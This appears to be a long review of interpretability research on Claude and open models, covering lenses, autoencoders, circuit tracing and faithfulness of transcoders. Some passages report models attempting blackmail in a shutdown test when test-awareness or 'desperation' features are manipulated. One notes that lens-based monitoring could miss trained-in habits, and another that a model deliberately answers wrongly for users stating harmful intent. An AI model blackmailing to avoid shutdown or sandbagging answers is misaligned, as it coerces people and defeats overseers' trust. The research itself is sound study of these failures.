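The average covers 1,000 prompts, every token position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. Reading an activation h means multiplying it by J_ℓ, applying the usual rescaling and the unembedding, and ranking the tokens by score.

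Averaging over prompts separates what an activation represents from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. Suppose strengthening a direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.2 in all 1,000 prompts. In ten of them, which are about legs, it also raises the logit of "8" by 3. The average effect is 0.2 on "spider" and only 0.03 on "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

Because the J-lens is calculated from slopes, it estimates causal effects. An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from its intermediate activations, so it captures correlations. In Anthropic's tests, it tended to show the answer early, when the researchers wanted to see the steps before it. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to intermediate activations, works well in late layers but gives unreadable results in earlier ones.

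### Swapping a spider for an ant

At each layer, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction. Researchers can therefore measure how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions an activation contains, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers. After the swap, the model answers "6".

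This is close to an interchange intervention on a two-step algorithm that goes from clue to animal to number of legs, although the new value comes from the lens rather than from another run. On 50 questions of this type, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

To check whether the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8", the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers, which suggests that the model uses the concept of the animal before it has computed the number.

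They also tested whether different computations read the same direction. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Number swaps failed especially often. The model may store numbers in directions that don't correspond to single tokens, or calculate with them somewhere the lens doesn't reach.

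### A small share of the activity

At any moment, about 25 of the lens's directions are meaningfully active, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Their effect on the model's behaviour can be disproportionately large. The researchers estimated the intermediate concepts in 90 two-step questions without using the lens, then split each estimate into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held roughly 10–15% of the estimate's variance, yet swapping it redirected the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers stopped the new concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers.

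Other tasks hardly depend on these directions. When researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten strongest lens directions at every token across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but did not harm sentiment classification.

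A coarse causal explanation can be right about one use of a piece of information and wrong about another. Monitoring with the lens could therefore miss a bad habit entirely if training had made the habit automatic enough. Anthropic's researchers give this as one reason not to rely on the lens alone.

They also used the lens to repeat an earlier finding about Sonnet 4.5. In the blackmail test, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. Ablating their directions reduced the share of responses in which the model said it was being tested from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 responses. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written by an outside reviewer at Anthropic's invitation, cautions that the ablation may partly just stop the model from writing words like "test", and what a model writes affects what it does next.

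The reviewer also distinguishes interpretability of variables from interpretability of algorithms. The J-lens shows that "spider" is present and that later computation uses it, but not which components wrote or read it. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. Anthropic's researchers have not worked out what brings a concept into the J-lens directions. The lens is also limited to concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" (an attack hidden in text the model reads) appears as two separate words.

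### Replications and revisions

The reviewer repeated the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The results for multilingual prompts replicated, but those for poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because of mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This doesn't rule out a shortcut from "spider" to "8" in this model, though the reviewer suspects the questions were too easy. The reviewer still found Anthropic's overall evidence for a store of intermediate variables convincing.

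Results on smaller models conflict. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested, and using 150 passages instead of 30 barely helped. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's direction halfway through the model made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tried. The direction also predicted how the probabilities of other words would shift, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This confirms that the directions have the effects expected by construction, which is easier than showing that a model reasons with them.

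Anthropic could not tell whether the first third of a model contains no such concepts or whether the lens fails there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* suggests that lens failure is at least part of the explanation. The R-lens treats some nonlinear steps as constants when it calculates the slopes, so fewer errors build up on the way back to the early layers. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens found it at layer 14. In nearly all the models tested, ablating the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept damaged the answers more than ablating the J-lens direction did.

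Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a further version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates* in October. It adopts the R-lens's changes, and it also groups similar activations and calculates a separate average for each group. Learned weights then combine the averages, mostly by discarding groups that give poor readings. In early tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor.

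### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which pair a verbaliser with a reconstructor, can express relations that a list of words cannot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable when both parts started as plain copies of the model, because such a copy has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when it does.

Training has two stages. In the first stage, the researchers cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one. They trained the verbaliser to write the summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation more accurately. The reconstructor learns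 from the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the text readable.

The measure of success is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the autoencoder's error is 0.3, the share is 0.7. The first stage reached a share of 0.3 to 0.4, and the second reached 0.6 to 0.8.

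A false description can earn a higher reward than a true one. Suppose a passage is about the Tudors but never mentions Henry VIII. The description "English history" might leave an error of 0.5, while "a passage about Henry VIII" leaves 0.3 because the activations for the king and his dynasty are similar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found mistakes like this, where a description names a king who does not appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

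Intervening on a description can test whether what it describes affects the model's behaviour. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line about grabbing a carrot that had been used to study planning in Haiku. The verbaliser's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit, but it also quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. About half the time, the new rhyme ended in "mouse" or "house". The rabbit in the description therefore corresponded to something the model used, but the experiment does not show this for the white jacket.

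In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They found this likely cause without tracing a circuit.

### Success as debugging

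Neel Somani, whose own project looks for formally verified descriptions of circuits, thinks the dispute between Gao and Nanda persists because the field has never agreed on what would count as success. An explanation that people find clear may still fail when someone intervenes, and a purely scientific explanation need not help anyone repair a model. Somani proposes "debuggability" as the goal, and it has three stages:

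1. Localise the fault. For a stated set of inputs, find the mechanism responsible, and determine whether the fault can ever occur without it.
2. Fix it predictably, without changing the model's other behaviour on those inputs.
3. Certify the fix by proving that it works for every input in the set, including those nobody has tried.

The neuron from an earlier example, which computes max(0, a + c − 3), illustrates this. Suppose a ranges from 0 to 2 and c from 4 to 6, and the model misbehaves whenever the neuron's output exceeds 4. The sum a + c is always at least 4, so the output is always a + c − 3. Its maximum is 5, so the model can misbehave.

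Halving the weight on *a* lowers the maximum to 4 and removes the fault, but it also changes acceptable outputs, such as the 3 that the neuron gives when *a* is 2 and *c* is 4. Capping the output at 4 removes the fault and leaves every acceptable output unchanged. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

Somani requires each explanation to be exact on its set of inputs, but not complete or unique. Several mechanisms may contribute to a behaviour, and researchers may describe them at different levels. If the model can produce the same fault in another way, a formal search should find an input that shows it. This standard allows coarser explanations than circuit tracing usually aims for, but it is much stricter about errors. An interchange intervention accuracy of 94% would not meet it. Lens swaps that work 70% of the time and edited descriptions that work half the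 time can help locate a fault, but neither gives a predictable fix.

Researchers have so far completed formal proofs only for small models or parts of models. Somani considers ordinary attention the main obstacle, because the programs that search for proofs handle it badly, and suggests designing models with a different kind of attention. Somani also rules out proving that a leading model will never produce harmful output, and compares the problem to verifying Chrome, where engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely but not that the browser will never crash.

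Even this narrower goal requires describing the inputs and the fault exactly. That is easy for a model that closes brackets in Python lists of up to 20 items. It is much harder to specify every conversation in which a model might deceive someone, or to define deception precisely enough for a proof.

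## Whether knowing the path improves prediction

Tracing a path takes much more work than labelling a feature. It improves predictions only if a feature's connections provide information that its label and its correlation with behaviour do not. Labels are usually based on the texts a feature responds to and the tokens it promotes, but two features that are similar in both respects can still have different effects.

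### Two features for green

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), of Anthropic, describe two similar features with different effects in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. They asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two of the active features, A and B, seemed to represent green. Both fired on the same token, were in similar middle layers, promoted words for green and responded most strongly to computer code about the colour. Inhibiting feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting feature A had no effect.

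The two features feed into different later ones. Feature A mostly activates features for hex codes, which specify colours in web pages (00FF00 is pure green). Feature B activates features for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggests that A should matter when someone asks for a hex code. When asked "What is the hex value of green?", the model normally answered 00FF00, but with A inhibited it answered 0000FF, which is blue. Knowing the connections made it possible to predict an effect on a new prompt that the usual descriptions of the two features gave no reason to expect.

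To find a feature's main connections, the researchers could start from the virtual weight between two features, the fixed product of what one writes and what the other reads. But millions of features share the residual stream, so even unrelated ones can have large virtual weights between them. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear link to games. They therefore also took into account how often features are active together:

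TWERA_(i→j) = V_(i→j) × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j].

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) multiplies the virtual weight from feature i to feature j by the average activation of i over a large collection of text, with each token weighted by the activation of j. Suppose j is active on two tokens, with activations of 1 and 3, and i has activations of 2 and 6 there. The weighted average is (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/(1 + 3) = 5, so a virtual weight of 0.4 gives a TWERA of 2. If i has a virtual weight of 3 to another feature but the two are never active on the same token, their TWERA is 0.

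TWERA therefore partly measures correlation. A connection with a tiny virtual weight can rank high if its two features often fire together. TWERA also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that suppresses another is rarely active alongside it. It leaves out connections through attention heads. It covers only a single step, so the green example shows the value of knowing a feature's neighbours rather than a whole path to the output.

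### Ten groups of similar features

To see whether the example generalises, Goel, Kauvar and Turner collected 10 groups of three to five features. The features in a group had similar descriptions, but inhibiting only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and repeated this with the features in different orders. The score is

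(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1),

so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped more than promoted tokens did, but the gain is small. In a group of four, a score of 0.457 means the correct feature ranked 2.4 on average, and 0.355 means it ranked 2.1. With only ten groups, even the best score could be luck, since the average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.12 if Opus had ranked each group consistently but arbitrarily. The researchers also chose features that were hard to tell apart by their descriptions, so we can infer little from the test about how much connections would add for an ordinary feature, whose label may already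 be good enough.

In one example, a closer look at ordinary evidence can help distinguish features that seem alike. Three features seemed to represent blue when the model answered a question about the colour of a sapphire. One was a general colour feature, as the texts that activated it already suggested. Another represented red, green and blue as a group, which was clear from its downstream features. Only the third led the model to name the colour blue, and inhibiting it changed the answer to "red".

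The researchers applied the same method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Several "desperation" features had similar descriptions, but only one had downstream features that suggested feeling desperate and acting on it, while the others led to features for discussing desperation. Strengthening that one feature made the model use blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect. Knowing the downstream features would therefore help an auditor decide which feature to watch, although this is a single case and the labels for the downstream features are the researchers' interpretation.

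An earlier experiment provides better evidence about longer paths. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts to check their attribution graphs, they also measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's activation predicted this change worst, its direct edge to the output predicted it better, and its influence over all routes through the graph, including those with many steps, predicted it best. So the path added some predictive information beyond the feature's activation and direct effect. But the experiment tested only predictions of how much the output would change, not what it would change to, and each prediction was for the prompt used to build the graph.

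### Wrong answers for harmful users

A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows more of what tracing can contribute. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. They then put a statement of harmful intent before each question. For example, a user might say they plan to poison a neighbour and then ask which of two plants is toxic. With these statements added, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%.

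Even with the harmful statement present, a "correct answer" feature, which normally marks the right option, was still stronger on that option in about 93% of cases. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the wrong answers, that the statement changed which option the model represented as correct. Researchers can get this evidence just by reading a feature, without tracing a path.

Another possibility was that the model selected the right answer as usual and a late layer then reversed the choice. If so, the attention heads that normally pick out the right option should still have attended to it. They often attended to the wrong one, so the interference had to come earlier.

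The researchers found a feature that fires when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing this "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, so the feature acts by changing what those heads attend to.

They had expected this feature to work against the "correct answer" feature, but the interaction was negligible. Instead, it interacted with "harm detection" features at the answer options and lowered attention to them. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The table shows the measured accuracy next to invented attention scores that illustrate the proposed mechanism.

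| Condition | Score, right option | Score, wrong option | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| Harmful statement | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 48.1% |
| "Refuse and redirect" suppressed | 4 | 2 | 93% |
| "Harm detection" raised on the wrong option | 1 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 81% |
| "Harm detection" suppressed on the right option | 4 | 1.5 | No consistent recovery |

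The fourth row is the best evidence that knowing the path improved prediction. Strengthening the harm signal on the wrong option raised accuracy, as the mechanism implies. Someone who knew only that signs of harm accompany wrong answers would have expected more wrong answers. The mechanism also implies that removing the signal from the right option should raise accuracy, but this did not reliably do so. The model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers, and unexplained error components also interacted with the "refuse and redirect" feature.

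A developer who only wanted to restore the right answers would not have needed most of the tracing. The feature fired consistently on the harmful questions, so the developer might have found it by searching for correlated features and then steering them. Tracing ruled out a late reversal and led the researchers to search for other features with the same kind of interaction. They found one for users who list medical symptoms, whom the model tends to send to a doctor. They do not know where the mechanism came from, but the base model, before chatbot training, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements.

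### The right answer by the wrong route

Several of these conclusions rest on interventions that had the expected effect, but such interventions can still mislead researchers about how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls one form of this problem an interpretability illusion, which can occur when researchers patch a single direction rather than a whole component.

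They illustrate it with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The signal travels through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero, though it would affect the output if it were not. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. Their sum is 5 in the first run and 1 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which the network never uses. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the direction carries the input.

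Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search on GPT-2 small, in the task of choosing between Mary and John, to look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. Patching the direction they found in one MLP's neurons lowered the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, patching lowered the preference by 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. A direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Patching it lowered the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after a similar removal. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction and the name movers read from it, as the known circuit predicts.

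Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to both the word "illusion" and the test. In the small network, h₃ does carry the signal. But after removing the part of the h₃ direction that the output weights ignore, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct answer. They add that the suspicious patches in GPT-2 changed the model's choice of name at most 4.2% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything, since their own studies routinely get much higher figures.

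Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if it does not change the answer on its own, because several components usually contribute to the answer together. They had also conceded that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in the small network, where a change of coordinates exchanges the two. The objection to their test is therefore sound, but it does not account for the GPT-2 result. Patching the whole MLP, which requires no choice of direction, gave no sign that the MLP normally passes on the order of the names.

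The problem also affects methods for editing facts. These methods can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by changing the weights of one MLP, and earlier research had found that this works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

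### How often interventions mislead

Interventions often put a model into a state it would not reach by itself. Suppose the values of two neurons, plotted as a point, always stay within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. If a researcher takes the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods produce activations outside the natural range. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate hidden pathways.

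To measure the problem, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers then switched the pathways off to find which of 1,405,500 interventions had relied on them.

When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two common measures of how far an intervention moves the activations from natural ones did worse than guessing at picking out the successes that relied on a hidden pathway. These successes tended to look more natural than the others. A better check is to hold later neurons within the range they show when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. But this check was unreliable when each neuron in the hidden pathway stayed within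 its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

Distributed alignment search was especially prone to this problem because it looks for any direction that produces the right output. On the pronoun task, when the better check could detect the hidden pathways, 81 to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on them. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on one grammar task did, but only after researchers had barred the search from the directions that actually carry the information. The problem may therefore be rare in practice, but the check would miss pathways made of normal-looking neurons.

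In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models prompts with scrambled examples of a task, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish translations. They then added a steering vector that made the models do the task anyway. For comparison, they copied activations from a prompt with correct examples into all the remaining layers.

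| Intervention | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activations, all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| Natural activation, one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, full size | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The full-size vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural difference between the two prompts. Steering therefore worked without recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer when doing the task. The experiment covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. It does not show what the large vectors do instead.

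Shih and colleagues contrast this with an edit that the model uses in later computation. They trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down its state after each one. They then changed the internal representation of one state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state was the result of applying the move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the result usually changed to match. This shows that later computation uses the edited value as a state. They could establish this without knowing which components do the computing.

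The "desperation" experiment has not passed a test of this kind. Strengthening the feature can cause blackmail, but this does not show that the feature is the cause when a model resorts to blackmail unprompted. The same is true of the experiment in which steering suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests and made it misbehave.

### From correlation to cause in five stages

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes a routine for avoiding such mistakes:

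1. State in advance what to look for and what would count as finding it.
2. Extract candidate features, for example with a sparse autoencoder.
3. Intervene on the candidates to see whether they affect behaviour.
4. Repeat the tests with new words and new phrasing.
5. Measure how well the features work in practical use, alongside other safeguards.

Munigety tried this on GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task. The autoencoder had a feature for each of 16 names that fired strongly when that name was the right answer and weakly when it was the wrong one. These features had some causal effect, but the model did not depend on them, since it still chose the right name on 98% of prompts with 15 of them ablated.

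The features that distinguished the two roles most sharply tended to have smaller effects. The feature for "Sid" was over 300 times as active when Sid was the right answer, while the feature for "Jane" was 19 times as active when Jane was. Yet ablating the "Sid" feature had only about a third of the effect of ablating the "Jane" feature. The correlation between this activity ratio and the causal effect was −0.56. With only ten features, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time.

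The results for new phrasing are more relevant to the value of circuits. Munigety changed "John gave a drink to" to "it was John who handed a drink to". The features still fired reliably, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. The most important name mover head kept nearly all of its effect (0.96 of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts, compared with 1.02 before). A component of the known circuit was therefore a better guide than the features' activity to what would happen on the new prompts. However, the features still detected names as well as before, and the circuit would have added nothing for that purpose.

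In its last stage, the study estimates that a monitor built from these features would cut the cost of a customer service system's mistakes by 99%, but this figure depends on assumed costs and error rates. In testing, the monitor had to tell whether a given name was the right answer or absent from the prompt, which is easier than detecting that the model has chosen the wrong name. The study covers one small model, one task and one small autoencoder.

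### What would decide the question

The evidence so far suggests that knowing how features connect can improve predictions about interventions, particularly when features look alike or the prompt changes. In the cases of the hex code and the harm signal on the wrong option, the connections implied something that a label would not. There is much less evidence that this happens often, or that a complete path predicts more than a feature's immediate neighbours do.

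A larger test would draw several hundred features at random instead of selecting ones with similar descriptions. With 300 groups, the chance error in the average score would fall from about 0.12 to about 0.02, small enough to detect a gain of 0.1. One set of predictors would see each feature's label and its correlation with the model's behaviour, a second would also see the feature's immediate connections, and a third would see the whole path. All would record their predictions before anyone intervened.

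The prompts matter as much as the number of features. Researchers can inhibit a feature on a prompt they already have and see what happens, which takes less work than tracing its path. The predictors should therefore work from one set of prompts and be scored on others with different wording or a different purpose, as with the question about hex codes. The interventions should also stay close to the activations the model produces naturally. Otherwise, a method could score well by predicting the effects of routes the model never uses.

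## Whether traced circuits are true to the model

Two programs can sort a list by different steps and still produce the same result, so comparing their results won't show which steps either one took. Similarly, an explanation of a neural network may reproduce the model's output (behavioural faithfulness) without reaching it by the same steps as the model (mechanistic faithfulness).

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) suggests that unfaithfulness became a more serious problem when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes what a set of activations contains, so even a poor one doesn't mislead anyone about how the model computes. A transcoder replaces part of the computation and can produce the right outputs by a different method. It may then fail on unusual inputs that the original model handles correctly.

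### A transcoder that memorises

Olah demonstrates this with the absolute value, which is the sum of two simple units:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

If x is −0.7, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. Olah's toy model has a pair of these units for each number in a list. He trained transcoders to imitate the model on lists in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoders recovered both units for each number.

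He then repeated one particular list many times in the training data. This list, p, starts with 1, 1, 1 and is zero everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature for p as a whole. With simple numbers, such a feature computes

m = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and adds m to each of the first three outputs. On p, m is 1 and the outputs are 1, 1, 1, as they should be. If only one of the three numbers is nonzero, m is 0 and the ordinary features produce the answer. The ordinary features for these three numbers had shifted slightly so that they stayed off on p.

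The outputs match, but the toy model contains nothing that recognises p. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the toy model's first three outputs become 1.1, 1, 1, while the memorising feature gives 1.1, 1.1, 1.1. A researcher who traced this transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on x₁.

The transcoder learns the extra feature because training rewards it for using few features at a time, and the extra feature lets it handle p with one active feature instead of three. Olah found that memorisation required both repeated data and pressure towards sparsity, and depended on their product.

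His proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the model's Jacobian J (its table of slopes) as well as its outputs. For the first three numbers of p, the toy model's table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, but the memorising feature's table has 1 everywhere. The added penalty is

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

the sum of the squared differences, which is 6 here because six entries are 1 instead of 0. Computing the full tables for a large model would be too expensive, but comparing how the two respond to random small changes in the input gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, although the ordinary features were still slightly off.

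A transcoder can reduce the penalty by using features that have steep slopes but are barely active, which improves the match to the model's slopes without capturing the mechanism. Matching the slopes perfectly may also be undesirable because, if a model stores features in superposition, its slopes include side effects from neurons that several features share. Olah describes all of these results as preliminary.

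In real models, transcoders match the slopes only partly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) scores six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models on a scale where 1 means the slopes point in exactly the same direction. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a simpler substitute that keeps only a few of the MLP's own neurons. Nearly all of the transcoders' match came from features that were close copies of neurons. Transcoders still seem to recover a computation better than sparse autoencoders do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests both on a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, and the transcoder's vectors were about 53% closer to the true ones than the autoencoder's.

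Olah points out that requiring a transcoder to reproduce every MLP's output from that MLP's own input limits how far its steps can diverge from the model's. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to produce the same list after every step would probably be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this safeguard because a feature in an early layer can help predict the output of a much later one.

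### Two steps that become one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows what can go wrong in a network with weights set by hand. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = max(0, a − b − 1)

f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1)

h = max(0, d − c − 1)

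The second layer has one:

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1).

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. When both pairs differ, the four neurons add up to 2 and i is 1. When only one pair differs, they add up to 1 and i is 0.

The researchers trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the two steps. A cross-layer transcoder also reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but under enough sparsity pressure it used no features in the second layer at all. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. For example, a feature that computes

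max(0, a − b + c − d − 3)

is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 on the other 15 inputs.

A graph built from this transcoder links the inputs to e, f, g, h and i, but has no links from e, f, g or h to i. An ablation shows that the graph is wrong. On the input just described, e and g are both 1. Setting e to zero in the real network changes i from 1 to 0, but according to the graph it should change nothing.

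The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because it needs active features only in the first layer, while the two-step account needs them in both. An active feature can write to later layers with almost no increase in the penalty. Some penalties also depend on the size of a feature's output, but they usually measure the length of all its output vectors joined together. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers then adds √9 = 3 to the penalty, whereas nine separate features that each write one such vector would add 9.

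The researchers found signs of the same bias in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers.

Single-layer and cross-layer transcoders can also lead to different conclusions about a model. Gemma-2-2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", from a common software licence, with "sell". In the single-layer graph, features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for forms of "sell". The verb-list features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 other prompts. Suppressing the verb-list features made the model prefer "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented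 licence. The cross-layer graph had no such features and traced the answer mostly to particular words in the prompt, as if the model had memorised the licence.

Nobody knows the true mechanism in this case, so the cross-layer graph could be closer to it. But the verb features affect the model's output on text it cannot have memorised, which is some evidence that the cross-layer transcoder left out a real step.

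A commenter on the work wrote that unfaithfulness matters only if it causes wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers replied that two mechanisms can agree on every input and still differ, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. The toy network supports this reply, because four features like the one above match it exactly for all values between −1 and 1 and fail only outside that range. For example, when a is 3 and the other inputs are 0, the network gives 1 and the features give 0. Testing new inputs could therefore miss an error that ablating e reveals.

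The researchers suggest measuring the length of each output vector separately, so that the shortcut no longer has an advantage. A commenter who had tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but not the shorter ones.

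### Many circuits for one behaviour

A network may contain several circuits that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in this network on its own and found 85 that did the task perfectly. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Some of these interpretations come from forcing graded values into two categories. For example, a neuron's value might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if anything above 0.25 counts as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 0.75.

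The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons each raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms.

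Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, so language models may also have fewer because they must do many tasks. But a larger network can still have many explanations. In one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 for the task of choosing between Mary and John. Each circuit had to do the task with all other connections set to zero. After finding one, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections.

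The first two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total, and both gave the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, whereas two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The researchers found 20 circuits this way, with an average accuracy of 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Results on eight other tasks were similar.

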